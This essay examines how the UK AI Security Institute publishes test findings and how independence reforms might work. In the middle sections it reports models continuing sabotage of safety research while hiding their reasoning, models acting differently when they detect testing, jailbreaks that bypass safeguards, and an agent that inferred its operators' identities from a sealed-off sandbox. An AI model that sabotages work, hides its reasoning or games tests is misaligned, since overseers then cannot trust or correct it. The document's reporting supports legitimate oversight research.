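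Agenda-setting is the hardest kind of influence to detect, because it changes which questions the institute studies without making its answers dishonest. The institute concentrates on weapons, hacking and loss of control, which developers also like to discuss, and in February 2025 it stopped focusing on bias. But the government announced that change, and there is no sign that a company asked for it. The institute has also continued some work on everyday harms, publishing studies in 2026 of chatbots that flatter their users and of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

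The work on standards deserves more suspicion than it has received. In October 2026 the institute set out its views on best practice for frontier developers and how it would develop them with industry, and Burnham's announcement has since made this work more important. Companies have to be involved because they know what is practical. But large developers can afford elaborate safety procedures, and they would benefit from a standard that required smaller rivals to adopt their existing procedures. Such a standard would be closer to what Stigler described than anything in the institute's testing, and it could come about even if every test result the institute published were correct.

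## How does the way findings are published change how they are read?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can measure a model correctly and still leave readers with the wrong impression, depending on whether it names the model, what it puts in the headline and what it leaves out. In October 2024 it said it wanted both to verify companies' claims independently and to be a "constructive partner" to the same companies. These roles call for different choices about what to publish. A partner can send its findings to the company privately, but the public can use verification only if it learns which company's claims held up.

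### Naming models or hiding names

In May 2024, the AI Security Institute published its first set of results, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, without naming the five models it had tested. It called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and said that they came from major laboratories and that the public already used them. It gave no reason for hiding the names.

The colour names hid differences that users would have wanted to know about. When staff asked openly harmful questions without trying to trick the models, most models complied fairly rarely, but Green answered up to 28% of the questions in the institute's private set. Green also completed fewer than 10% of short software tasks, against 20 to 40% for Purple and Blue. People using Green that spring had no way to find this out. The institute sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model, so the companies knew more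 about the comparison than their customers did.

Journalists had to report the results without full details of the models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that nobody knew whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* described the models as four of the most used chatbots, which is more than the institute had said. Blaming chatbots in general was fair on jailbreaks, because every model that staff attacked complied with almost every question within five attempts. It was less fair to the developers whose models had refused when they weren't under attack.

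In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the AI Security Institute said it kept models anonymous because it wanted to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Anonymity makes the results hard to advertise, since a company can't point to its own model in them. But the institute still compared developers. Its experts needed 30 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of harmful request) for one company's recent model, and about ten times as long for another's. The institute attributed such gaps mainly to how much effort companies had put into their defences. Because the report didn't name the companies, those that had put in too little effort faced no public consequences.

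The anonymity was also one-sided. The institute credited improvements in some safeguards to OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, a method of safety training, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor conversations as they happen. It did not name any company whose safeguards were weak. Readers come to associate OpenAI and Anthropic with progress, so hiding the names of models reduced the advertising but did not remove it.

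Anonymity mostly kept ordinary customers from knowing which models were tested. Specialists may have been able to identify some of them, because one chart plots the models' resistance to attacks against their scores on GPQA, a public science test for which developers publish their own results. The chart labels the six providers only by letter.

Whether UK AISI names the models it tests seems to depend more on the kind of publication than on its date. It usually names the models in a study of one or two, and often leaves names out of a summary of many. Its blog index shows that it named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024, a year before the Trends Report left models unnamed, so it did not move steadily from hiding names to giving them.

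Findings that name a model reach more people, which has both benefits and drawbacks. Security experts widely cited the findings on Claude Mythos Preview, according to The New York Times, and Anthropic used them as publicity. But the institute also published a post in September 2026 titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". If the post had not named the model, nobody could have compared the result with what OpenAI had claimed about it at launch.

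### From the Trends Report to the headlines

In its press release for the Trends Report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government began its account of the findings by saying that safeguards were improving. It admitted that every system remained vulnerable, but in a subordinate clause of a sentence that ended with "huge strides are being made".

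Two trade publications covered the release in different ways. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* took its headline from the good news alone. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* gave both halves, and mentioned flaws in all the systems tested directly under the headline. Below the headlines, both articles stayed closer to the press release than to the Trends Report:

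| Question | Trends Report | Press release | Computer Weekly | UKTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could testers get round the safeguards? | Yes, with a universal jailbreak for every system | Every system vulnerable to "some form of bypass" | The same | The same |
| How much had safeguards improved? | 10 minutes' work for one model, over 7 hours for another released six months later, for biological misuse | From minutes to hours "between model generations" | From minutes to hours across "multiple model generations" | From minutes to hours, a 40-fold improvement |
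| Did models misbehave unprompted? | No evidence of spontaneous self-replication or deliberate underperformance | No "harmful or spontaneous behaviour" | The same | The same |

The first row loses the most detail. "Some form of bypass" could mean an occasional failure, but the institute had found attacks that worked across a range of malicious requests and drew out forbidden information almost as accurate as the model would give without safeguards.

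The 40-fold figure compares two models on biological misuse requests, which are among the most heavily defended against. The institute warned that progress elsewhere was much more limited. On one model, its experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests and ten minutes to find one for another kind of request. Neither article mentions that the figure applies only to biology, and Computer Weekly wrongly described the comparison as spanning several generations of models. The seven-hour attack on the better-defended model also succeeded, getting it to comply 89% of the time.

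The claim about harmful behaviour is broader than its evidence. Staff searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. They found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but a few detected that they were being tested and acted differently. The institute warned that its monitors might have missed subtler cases.

The institute's own summary says that safeguards "are improving, but vulnerabilities remain", but the government's press release gave more weight to the improvements. Two articles are a small sample, but they suggest that the emphasis of a press release affects how journalists report the findings, and that a careful journalist can restore some of the balance.

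This emphasis promoted the industry as a whole, because the press release named no company. It also promoted the government, which had reason to credit the institute's work for better safeguards. In its factsheet on the Trends Report, the UK government called that work "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI. The government's press officers stayed much closer to their institute's findings than the American commerce secretary did to CAISI's when he commented on DeepSeek.

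### When the developer prints the findings

Developers see at least some of UK AISI's findings before the public does, but it is unclear whether they can change the wording. The institute does not say in its May 2024 results, or in its April 2026 post on sabotage, whether a developer reviewed the text. METR, an American nonprofit, disclosed more in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines part of a risk report by Anthropic. METR disclosed that it had seen five passages missing from the public version, tried to mark the conclusions that depended on unpublished evidence, and included a section on redactions. Readers still cannot check those conclusions, but the marking helps them see which ones to treat with more care.

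Some of UK AISI's findings reach the public only through a company. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 with several pages of conclusions that the institute had supplied from pre-release tests. The institute's blog index lists no post about these tests.

Anthropic appears to have edited the institute's text lightly. The model's name is in square brackets throughout, presumably replacing a code name. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed the card to American spelling. The institute's conclusions now mix "behavior" with "defences" and "verbalised", so Anthropic probably changed some spellings in the quoted text without marking them. The spelling changes hardly matter, and Anthropic left in results that it had good reason to cut.

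The most damaging finding came from a test of whether Mythos 5 would sabotage AI safety research. Staff gave it the record of a task in which the sabotage had already begun. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The institute called the increase "noteworthy" and explained at some length why it might matter. It also reported that Mythos 5 never started sabotage by itself, and that models might never meet such a situation in real use.

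Anthropic's executive summary doesn't mention UK AISI or its finding that Mythos 5 did worst of the four models in a sabotage test. The summary describes Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of Mythos Preview, and better than that of other developers' models. UK AISI also helped produce evidence for the comparison with other developers. With the nonprofit Meridian Labs, it ran Petri, an automated test that Anthropic originally released, on models from several companies. Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for first place on nearly every measure. Someone who read only the summary would learn that Claude models behaved better than their rivals, but would not learn about the sabotage result.

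The summary is also more reassuring than the institute's findings about Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic wrote that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Within a few hours, the institute's testers found a jailbreak that worked on single hacking questions. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through an entire attack. Anthropic had other evidence for its view, including a public competition in which about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards produced no universal jailbreak. The institute also warned that its results were interim and that the time taken did not measure the safeguards' strength. The summary is therefore defensible, but few readers would guess from it that government testers had partly bypassed the safeguards within days.

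Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the card with four of Anthropic's earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says Anthropic reported the worse safety results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline", and calls this the clearest sign that it had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found a similar pattern at OpenAI. But their article also simplified the AI safety institute's finding. It describes Mythos 5 as about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, a result Anthropic's summary left out. It doesn't mention that this was true only when the sabotage was already under way, which makes the result less alarming.

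The institute had published an earlier round of the same kind of test itself, in the AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Some of its figures look quite different from those in Anthropic's card:

| Measure | Institute's post, April 2026 | Institute's text in Anthropic's card, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Mythos Preview tested | Before release | As released |
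| Mythos Preview continued the sabotage | 7% | 2% |
| Opus 4.7 continued the sabotage | 0% | 1% |
| Mythos 5 continued the sabotage | Not tested | 14% |
| Mythos Preview's output hid its reasoning about the sabotage | 65% of those cases | 68% of those cases |
| Mythos Preview refused to help with safety research | Almost never | Partly, in 14.6% of cases |

Mythos 5 looks seven times as likely as Mythos Preview to continue sabotage based on Mythos Preview's June figure, but only twice as likely based on its April figure of 7%. Between the two measurements, the institute switched to the released version of Mythos Preview and made its test scenarios more realistic. The institute's text in the card mentions both changes but not the earlier 7%, so only someone who had read both documents would notice that Mythos Preview's figure had dropped.

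The drop matters because the institute tested Mythos 5 before release and the other models as released. If Anthropic improved Mythos Preview shortly before launch, it may have done the same for Mythos 5, in which case the 14% figure makes the released model look worse than it is. If the new scenarios caused the drop, there is no reason to expect that Mythos 5 improved before release. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

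The institute was no harsher in its own post than in the text it gave Anthropic. It called the absence of spontaneous sabotage its most encouraging finding and wrote that the results on continued sabotage "warrant close attention". As with the Trends Report, most of the softening was in summaries written by others.

### Security or courtesy?

Some secrecy protects the tests. In its 2024 statement, the AI Safety Institute said it kept details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, since a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. It also said it would restrict the publication of "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". Restrictions on proprietary information mostly protect companies, while those on national security information are meant to protect the public, and those on "sensitive" information could serve either purpose.

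Outsiders can often tell the two apart by asking what an attacker would gain from the missing information. For example, the Trends Report leaves out the details of high-risk tasks, which is easy to justify because those details could help someone cause harm.

It is harder to tell whether models' names are withheld for security or as a courtesy. Naming a model whose safeguards can be broken in 30 minutes would tell criminals which one to use. But this argument is weaker once the company has fixed or replaced the model, and it doesn't justify withholding the name of a model that did well. The institute may have left out that name to avoid advertising the model, which would be neither a security measure nor a courtesy. Readers have to guess the reason for each omission unless the institute states it.

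It also matters whether the secrecy ends. In February 2026 UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that had worked against the best-defended systems. Publishing the method allowed an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to try it on newer defences. By June the company had spent about five days using it on another Claude model fitted with Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's system card reports that Trajectory Labs had some success with single questions but found no universal jailbreak. By contrast, the names of the models in the Trends Report are still secret a year later, although several of them must be out of date. The government's press release said the report was becoming a regular publication, but the institute's index lists no second edition as of 26 October 2026.

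A body that keeps secrets only for security should be willing to publish findings that embarrass it, and UK AISI has done so. In April 2026 it reported that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent running in a sealed-off part of its research platform, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the agent's human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Outsiders would probably never have heard of this otherwise, so it is better evidence of openness than UK AISI's report on the summer's hacking incident, part of which outsiders had already seen. Neither case shows that the institute is equally open about developers, because it was writing about itself and had no partner to offend.

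### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Experiments on other subjects suggest that an institute would lose little or no trust by reporting the uncertainty in its findings, at least when it does so in numbers. An institute that expects to lose trust might still leave out margins of error.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a statistic on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range or, in several experiments, with a sentence warning that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the warning was in words.

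In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles, Dryhurst and colleagues (2023) tested whether this held for a more politically charged subject. In an international experiment with 10,519 people, adding a range to a COVID-19 statistic slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the source. Two further studies found similarly small effects for forecasts and for environmental and economic figures. Vague statements that a figure was uncertain lowered trust more, and could lower trust in the source as well, though the effect varied.

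UK AISI tends to express uncertainty in words, which is the riskier form. In its April post on sabotage, it told readers to interpret the results cautiously, and its caveats about Mythos Preview's hacking were also verbal. If these experiments apply to AI tests, the institute could have added a range for the number of completed attacks and lost very little trust.

However, a range covers only the uncertainty from having few attempts. The institute's most important caveats are about whether a test resembles the real world, for example when a simulated network has no defenders. Admitting that kind of weakness probably reduces trust more than giving a range does. In *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health information about COVID-19*, Schneider, Freeman, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans graphics about whether eye protection reduces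 infection. People who were told that the evidence was low quality trusted it less than people who were told nothing about its quality, but the difference was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Describing the evidence as "moderate" made no significant difference.

Some loss of trust is appropriate when the evidence is weak. The result also suggests that people who are told nothing about the quality of the evidence assume it is reasonably good. If so, a press release or executive summary that omits the caveats leads readers to trust the findings more than the tests justify.

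Developers may gain in a similar way just from having been tested. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk, Kühne and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label increased their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it, even when the stakes were high. Customers may react the same way when they read in a launch announcement that a government institute tested the model.

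## Does independence raise credibility, and which reforms would provide it?

Independence can make testers far more accurate, but it seems to improve their credibility less. The best evidence on accuracy comes from pollution auditors in India, and the best on credibility comes from experiments about medical and food research. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on an AI safety institute, so we should apply these results to UK AISI cautiously.

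### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its licence for a false report. The regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. But auditors and factories admitted that a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

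In a two-year field experiment with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules. They made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average of 24,000 that the other factories reported paying.
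- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

To set the pay, the researchers scored each auditor on each pollutant *p*:

Δₚ = (auditor's reading − repeated reading) / *s*ₚ

Here *s*ₚ is the standard deviation of the repeated readings, which puts different pollutants on one scale. A score of zero is a perfect match, and a negative score means the audit made the factory look cleaner than the repeated readings did. The researchers averaged the scores, then paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees, so rewarding accuracy did not raise total fees.

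Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory was within the legal limit, often with a reading just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The factories also reduced their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories reduced theirs most. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

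UK AISI already has part of this arrangement, because public money pays for its tests. But developers can still refuse to be tested, and nobody routinely repeats the institute's work. Duflo and colleagues introduced their changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another. Random checks, for example, do little good if an auditor still needs the factory to hire it again. So we can't assume that public funding alone gives UK AISI most of the benefit.

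The comparison is also imperfect in other ways. Gujarat's auditors reported false numbers, whereas the main worry about UK AISI is that it might omit findings or word them gently. Repeating a published test would not reveal an unpublished one. There is also a standard way to measure pollution, while two honest teams can get different scores from the same AI model because they gave it different instructions or more computing time.

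### Do people notice industry ties?

Doctors trust a clinical trial less when a drug company has paid for it, even if the trial is rigorous. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed 269 physicians short summaries of trials of three invented drugs. They varied each trial's rigor (low, medium or high) and the funder named in the summary (none, a drug company, or the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency). According to Darrow (2012), in *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*, the doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones, but they were less willing to believe and act on company-funded results whatever the trial's quality. Kesselheim and colleagues found this worrying because they thought a trial's methods should matter more than who paid for it.

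The effect may not be large everywhere. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing these in an abstract greatly changed doctors' confidence in the study's conclusions.

If specialists judge AI tests the way the doctors in Kesselheim's study judged drug trials, some of them will discount UK AISI's sound findings because of its links to OpenAI and Anthropic. Cutting those links would make the institute more credible but wouldn't improve its tests, and an institute with poor tests would gain credibility in the same way.

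The public also reacts to company involvement. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked 526 Americans about a planned study of trans fats in food. Each person read that the study would be run by one of 15 combinations of four partners: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning nonprofit. They rated, on a seven-point scale, how fair they expected the research to be. Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points. In a second experiment, which asked 627 people about a study of genetically modified grain, it lowered the rating by 0.73 points.

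The case most like UK AISI's is a government agency working with a company:

| Partners | Fairness, trans fats | Fairness, modified grain |
|---|---|---|
| Government agency alone | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| Government agency and Kellogg's | 4.17 | 4.14 |
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |

Only about 30 to 40 people rated each of these combinations, so the individual figures are rough. But across all the combinations, adding a government agency made no measurable difference to how fair people thought the research would be, which suggests that government involvement does not offset a company's. Adding the nonprofit raised the rating by 0.41 points in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, less than half as much as adding Kellogg's lowered it.

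In a third experiment, 222 people explained their views in their own words. When Kellogg's was a partner, 77% wrote something negative about the partnership, compared with 28% when it was not.

Safeguards only partly offset this damage. A follow-up, *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*, tested three: a rule keeping funders at arm's length, an independent advisory board, and a promise to publish all data and analyses. In an experiment with 1,263 people, a company partner lowered the fairness rating by between 0.96 and 1.27 points, depending on the other partners. The arm's-length rule raised the rating by 0.42 points and the advisory board by 0.28. The effect of open data was 0.17, too small to distinguish from chance.

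Combining safeguards did not help much either. Among a further 1,076 people, those who heard about two or three safeguards were no more reassured than those who heard about one. When people read about a university working with Kellogg's, their average ratings ranged from 4.45 with no safeguard to 5.20 with the best combination. When the university worked with the nonprofit instead, the lowest average was 5.51.

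These participants were American online workers judging imaginary studies, and the follow-up told them that critics had complained about conflicts of interest in earlier research, which may have made them more suspicious. Kellogg's was also a full partner in the research, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly supply UK AISI with models to test. I still expect the general pattern to hold, because most people will not look into the difference between working with a company and testing its products. An institute could adopt rules that made it much more accurate, as Gujarat did, and see only a small change in public trust.

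### When disclosure backfires

Telling people about a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports a laboratory experiment with 147 students. Some of them, the estimators, guessed the value of coins in a jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them a suggested value. The experimenters paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for their estimator's accuracy too, but paid others more the higher the estimator guessed. Only some estimators learned of this conflict.

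Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the advisers' average suggestions for jars that actually held $18.16 on average:

| What the adviser was paid for | Average suggestion | Amount above the adviser's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High guesses, conflict hidden | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, conflict disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

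Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Some advisers may have inflated their advice because they expected estimators to discount it, and others may have felt that a warning made it fair to mislead. The estimators did discount the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less when they knew about the conflict of interest than when they didn't.

Later experiments found that disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can put pressure on the person receiving the advice. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) describe one in which advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of people followed the advice without disclosure and 81% with it. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure fell when someone other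 than the adviser told them privately.

Cain and Banker (2020) note in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory results disagree, but argue that disclosure tends to work in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious.

Much of this does not apply to AI testing. Nobody pays UK AISI's staff according to how impressed the public is, and a newspaper reader feels no embarrassment about doubting them. But it is still difficult to know how far to discount advice. A reader who learns that OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the institute's research fund cannot tell how that should affect their trust in a test of GPT-6 Astra. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted conflicted advice better when they saw it beside unconflicted advice and both were clearly labelled. For AI tests, that would mean publishing results from two testers together,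 at least one of which had no ties to the developer.

### Five reforms compared

Each of the main proposals deals with a different kind of dependence:

| Reform | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that can compel access | Developers' power to refuse a test | American control over exports of models | Companies may volunteer less information |
| UK AISI set up in law | Ministers' power to reshape it at will | Developers' control of access, the Treasury's control of money | Time in Parliament, less flexibility |
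| Public register of interests | Hidden shareholdings and funding | Hopes of a future job, need for access | Loss of privacy, harder recruitment |
| Fixed rules on testing and publishing | Bargaining over individual findings | Developers' choice whether to take part | Tests that are easier to prepare for |
| Guaranteed publication rights | A company's veto over a report | Its choice of tester and its redactions | Greater risk to trade secrets |

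### A regulator that can compel access

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a dedicated British AI regulator. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the proposed regulator could compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when it found harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute praised UK AISI's technical ability but said nothing connected its findings to regulatory action.

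The Gujarat experiment supports this argument. Factories there could not turn away the auditor, and they probably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, who also made the largest cuts. But it had the same powers before the experiment and made little use of the audits because it did not believe them. A British regulator with strong powers would also need testers whose results it could rely on.

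Even supporters of regulation worry that companies would stop confiding in UK AISI if a regulator could use what they said against them. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie proposes keeping the institute and the regulator separate and strictly limiting what they share. Companies already trust the institute not to pass their secrets to existing regulators, and financial services dealt with a similar problem decades ago. The post also compares the institute to a fire alarm, which warns of danger but doesn't replace sprinklers and fire exits.

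Separating the institute from the regulator would protect confidential information but weaken the link between testing and enforcement that makes a regulator useful. If UK AISI found a dangerous flaw and could not tell the regulator, the regulator would have to find it on its own. One solution is to let the institute report serious dangers to the regulator while keeping ordinary weaknesses private, and to publish a definition of "serious".

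Giving test results legal consequences would also increase the pressure on testers. UK AISI's scores cannot currently block a release, so developers have limited reason to dispute them. They would have much more reason if a law set a threshold. In Gujarat, false pollution readings clustered just below the legal limit, and outsiders could look for the same pattern in AI results if the regulator published all the scores.

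Not everyone wants a single regulator. In a Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a member of the previous government argued that existing regulators should apply common principles and balance them against growth and innovation. The peer also praised UK AISI as something Britain was doing well. Relying on existing regulators suits uses of AI that already have one, such as medicine, but it does less to address a model's general ability to hack, which no single sector's regulator oversees.

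British law also could not override American law. A British regulator could fine a developer or keep its model off the British market, but it could not make the US government permit an export. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that a Commons committee warned in July that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies for access. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees with each other instead of leaving access to commercial contracts. Such a guarantee would address the problem Britain faced in autumn 2026, although the US government could break it and would probably want something in return.

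### Putting the institute into law

Ministers changed UK AISI's name and narrowed its scope in 2025, and the prime minister moved it to another department in 2026. None of these changes required an act of Parliament. A law could give the institute its own board, protect its director from dismissal for an unwelcome finding and require it to publish. The institute would still depend on the government for money. It would also depend on developers for access to models, unless the law let it compel that access.

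The argument for combining testing with enforcement in one body is that it could act on findings sooner. The Mint columnist favours giving UK AISI "more teeth" for this reason, and compares it to the American aviation regulator. But an institute that could block a release would have to defend its tests in court, so it would probably choose established tests over new ones that might reveal more. Keeping the institute as an independent laboratory alongside a regulator would avoid much of this problem.

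Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but had not done so by early December 2026. In August, the law firm TLT wrote in its *AI Brief* (2026) that the arrival of Andy Burnham's government brought the prospect of regulation closer. In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted that a power to compel access would still require legislation, and a Commons committee called for such legislation that month. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British bill, so neither a regulator nor a statutory institute looked imminent.

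### A register of interests

A public register would list the shares, outside jobs and recent employers of UK AISI's senior staff, along with the companies that fund its projects. The coin-jar experiment is only weak evidence against a register, because its advisers could not get rid of their conflict, whereas an official can often sell shares or stay out of a test. Sah and Loewenstein, in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who have to disclose conflicts tend to avoid them. A register is therefore likely to help more by leading staff to avoid conflicts than by informing readers.

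A public register of interests would do little about conflicts that staff cannot avoid. Staff cannot declare job offers they have not yet received, and the institute would still need developers to give it access to their models. Publishing a junior tester's finances would also be intrusive, and could put off recruits who have already accepted lower pay. The institute could limit the public register to staff who choose which models to test or who approve reports, and require everyone else to declare their interests privately.

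The register would also need to record what the institute did about each interest. For example, readers who learn that a manager used to work at OpenAI also need to know whether the manager took part in testing OpenAI's models. If the manager did not, readers have no need to discount the test results because of the manager's old job.

### Rules fixed in advance

UK AISI could announce in advance which models it will test, which results it will publish and how long a developer has to fix a flaw before publication. It would then have less room to soften a report, because the developer would have accepted the terms before anyone knew the result. UK AISI would decide only once, at the start, whether to risk losing access to a developer's models, instead of facing that decision with every awkward finding.

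Developers could refuse the terms. They could also prepare for tests whose details they knew, so the institute should publish the topics of its tests but keep the questions secret. It would need an exception allowing it to withhold findings that would help attackers, and a rule requiring it to at least disclose when it has used that exception.

Gujarat's experience suggests that rules of this kind need someone to check them. Its auditors already had to use a standard form and meet an annual deadline, and they filed false reports on time. A second body could repeat a random sample of UK AISI's tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings. If each report had a 20% chance of a check, and a check always exposed a distortion, the probability of exposing at least one of *k* distorted reports would be:

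1 − 0.8ᵏ

A 20% random sample would have a 67% chance of including at least one distorted report if there were five, and an 89% chance if there were ten. With only 14 known sets of findings about named models in two years, such a sample would cover about three of them, so a higher rate would make sense. The reviewers should draw their sample from every test the institute has completed, including unpublished ones, because otherwise they could not detect omissions.

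Repeating a full test can take weeks, and for a closed model it would require the developer's permission or a legal power. Rereading a sample of the original transcripts would take less work. It would show whether the published account matched what the model did, but it would not catch a badly designed test.

### The right to publish

Developers have already accepted limits on their control over some outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six METR staff members would get access similar to that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The company compared these evaluators to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

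OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

These terms would be a good minimum for UK AISI, if it does not already have them, because they rule out a veto. Anthropic and OpenAI would also find them hard to refuse, since a government laboratory has at least as strong a claim to them as a nonprofit. Redaction would remain a weak point, as the argument over METR's blacked-out report showed. An outside arbiter would help by reading the redacted passages and judging whether they were really confidential.

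Under the agreements, the developer still chooses who examines it, so evaluators lack the kind of independence that auditors gained in Gujarat. Mint notes that Anthropic's chief executive recommended METR, and that there are questions about METR's independence. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the columnist that there should be a range of evaluators and that UK AISI would be a good candidate.

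Having several evaluators could make matters worse if developers were free to choose the most lenient one. The government thinks Britain's AI testing industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who want UK AISI to support the industry, suggest that the UK Accreditation Service should certify its firms, but Gujarat's auditors were certified too. To avoid the same result, developers could pay into a common fund, which a public body could use to hire a randomly chosen testing firm for each model. This would most closely copy the Gujarat experiment, and UK AISI would not have to promote an industry whose work it might also have to judge.

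### What the voluntary model offers

The present arrangement has let UK AISI act quickly. It began testing without waiting for Parliament, and it can change its methods whenever models change. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released. A law drafted in 2023 might well have required tests that the best models had made useless by 2026.

Voluntary access can also be deeper than compulsory access. A company that expects help from testers may let them talk to its engineers and try unfinished safeguards, as OpenAI did in 2025. If it expects a penalty, it may provide only what its lawyers say it must. Deeper access matters because testers who don't know how a model works can easily underestimate it.

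These benefits depend on companies continuing to want the institute's help. oliritchie points out that they currently get a useful service for free, but may have less reason to use it as models become more dangerous. For example, once UK AISI has told a company about a serious risk, the company might face a negligence claim if it released the model anyway. It could avoid such a claim by not asking the institute to test the model. A voluntary system might therefore work well for fairly safe models but fail for those that most need testing.

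The government could leave cooperation voluntary, and keep most of its benefits, while holding in reserve a power to compel access. Developers who cooperated would never face it, and UK AISI could go on meeting their engineers informally. Parliament would have to create the power in advance, because if ministers waited until a developer refused access to a dangerous model, the model could be on sale long before the law passed.
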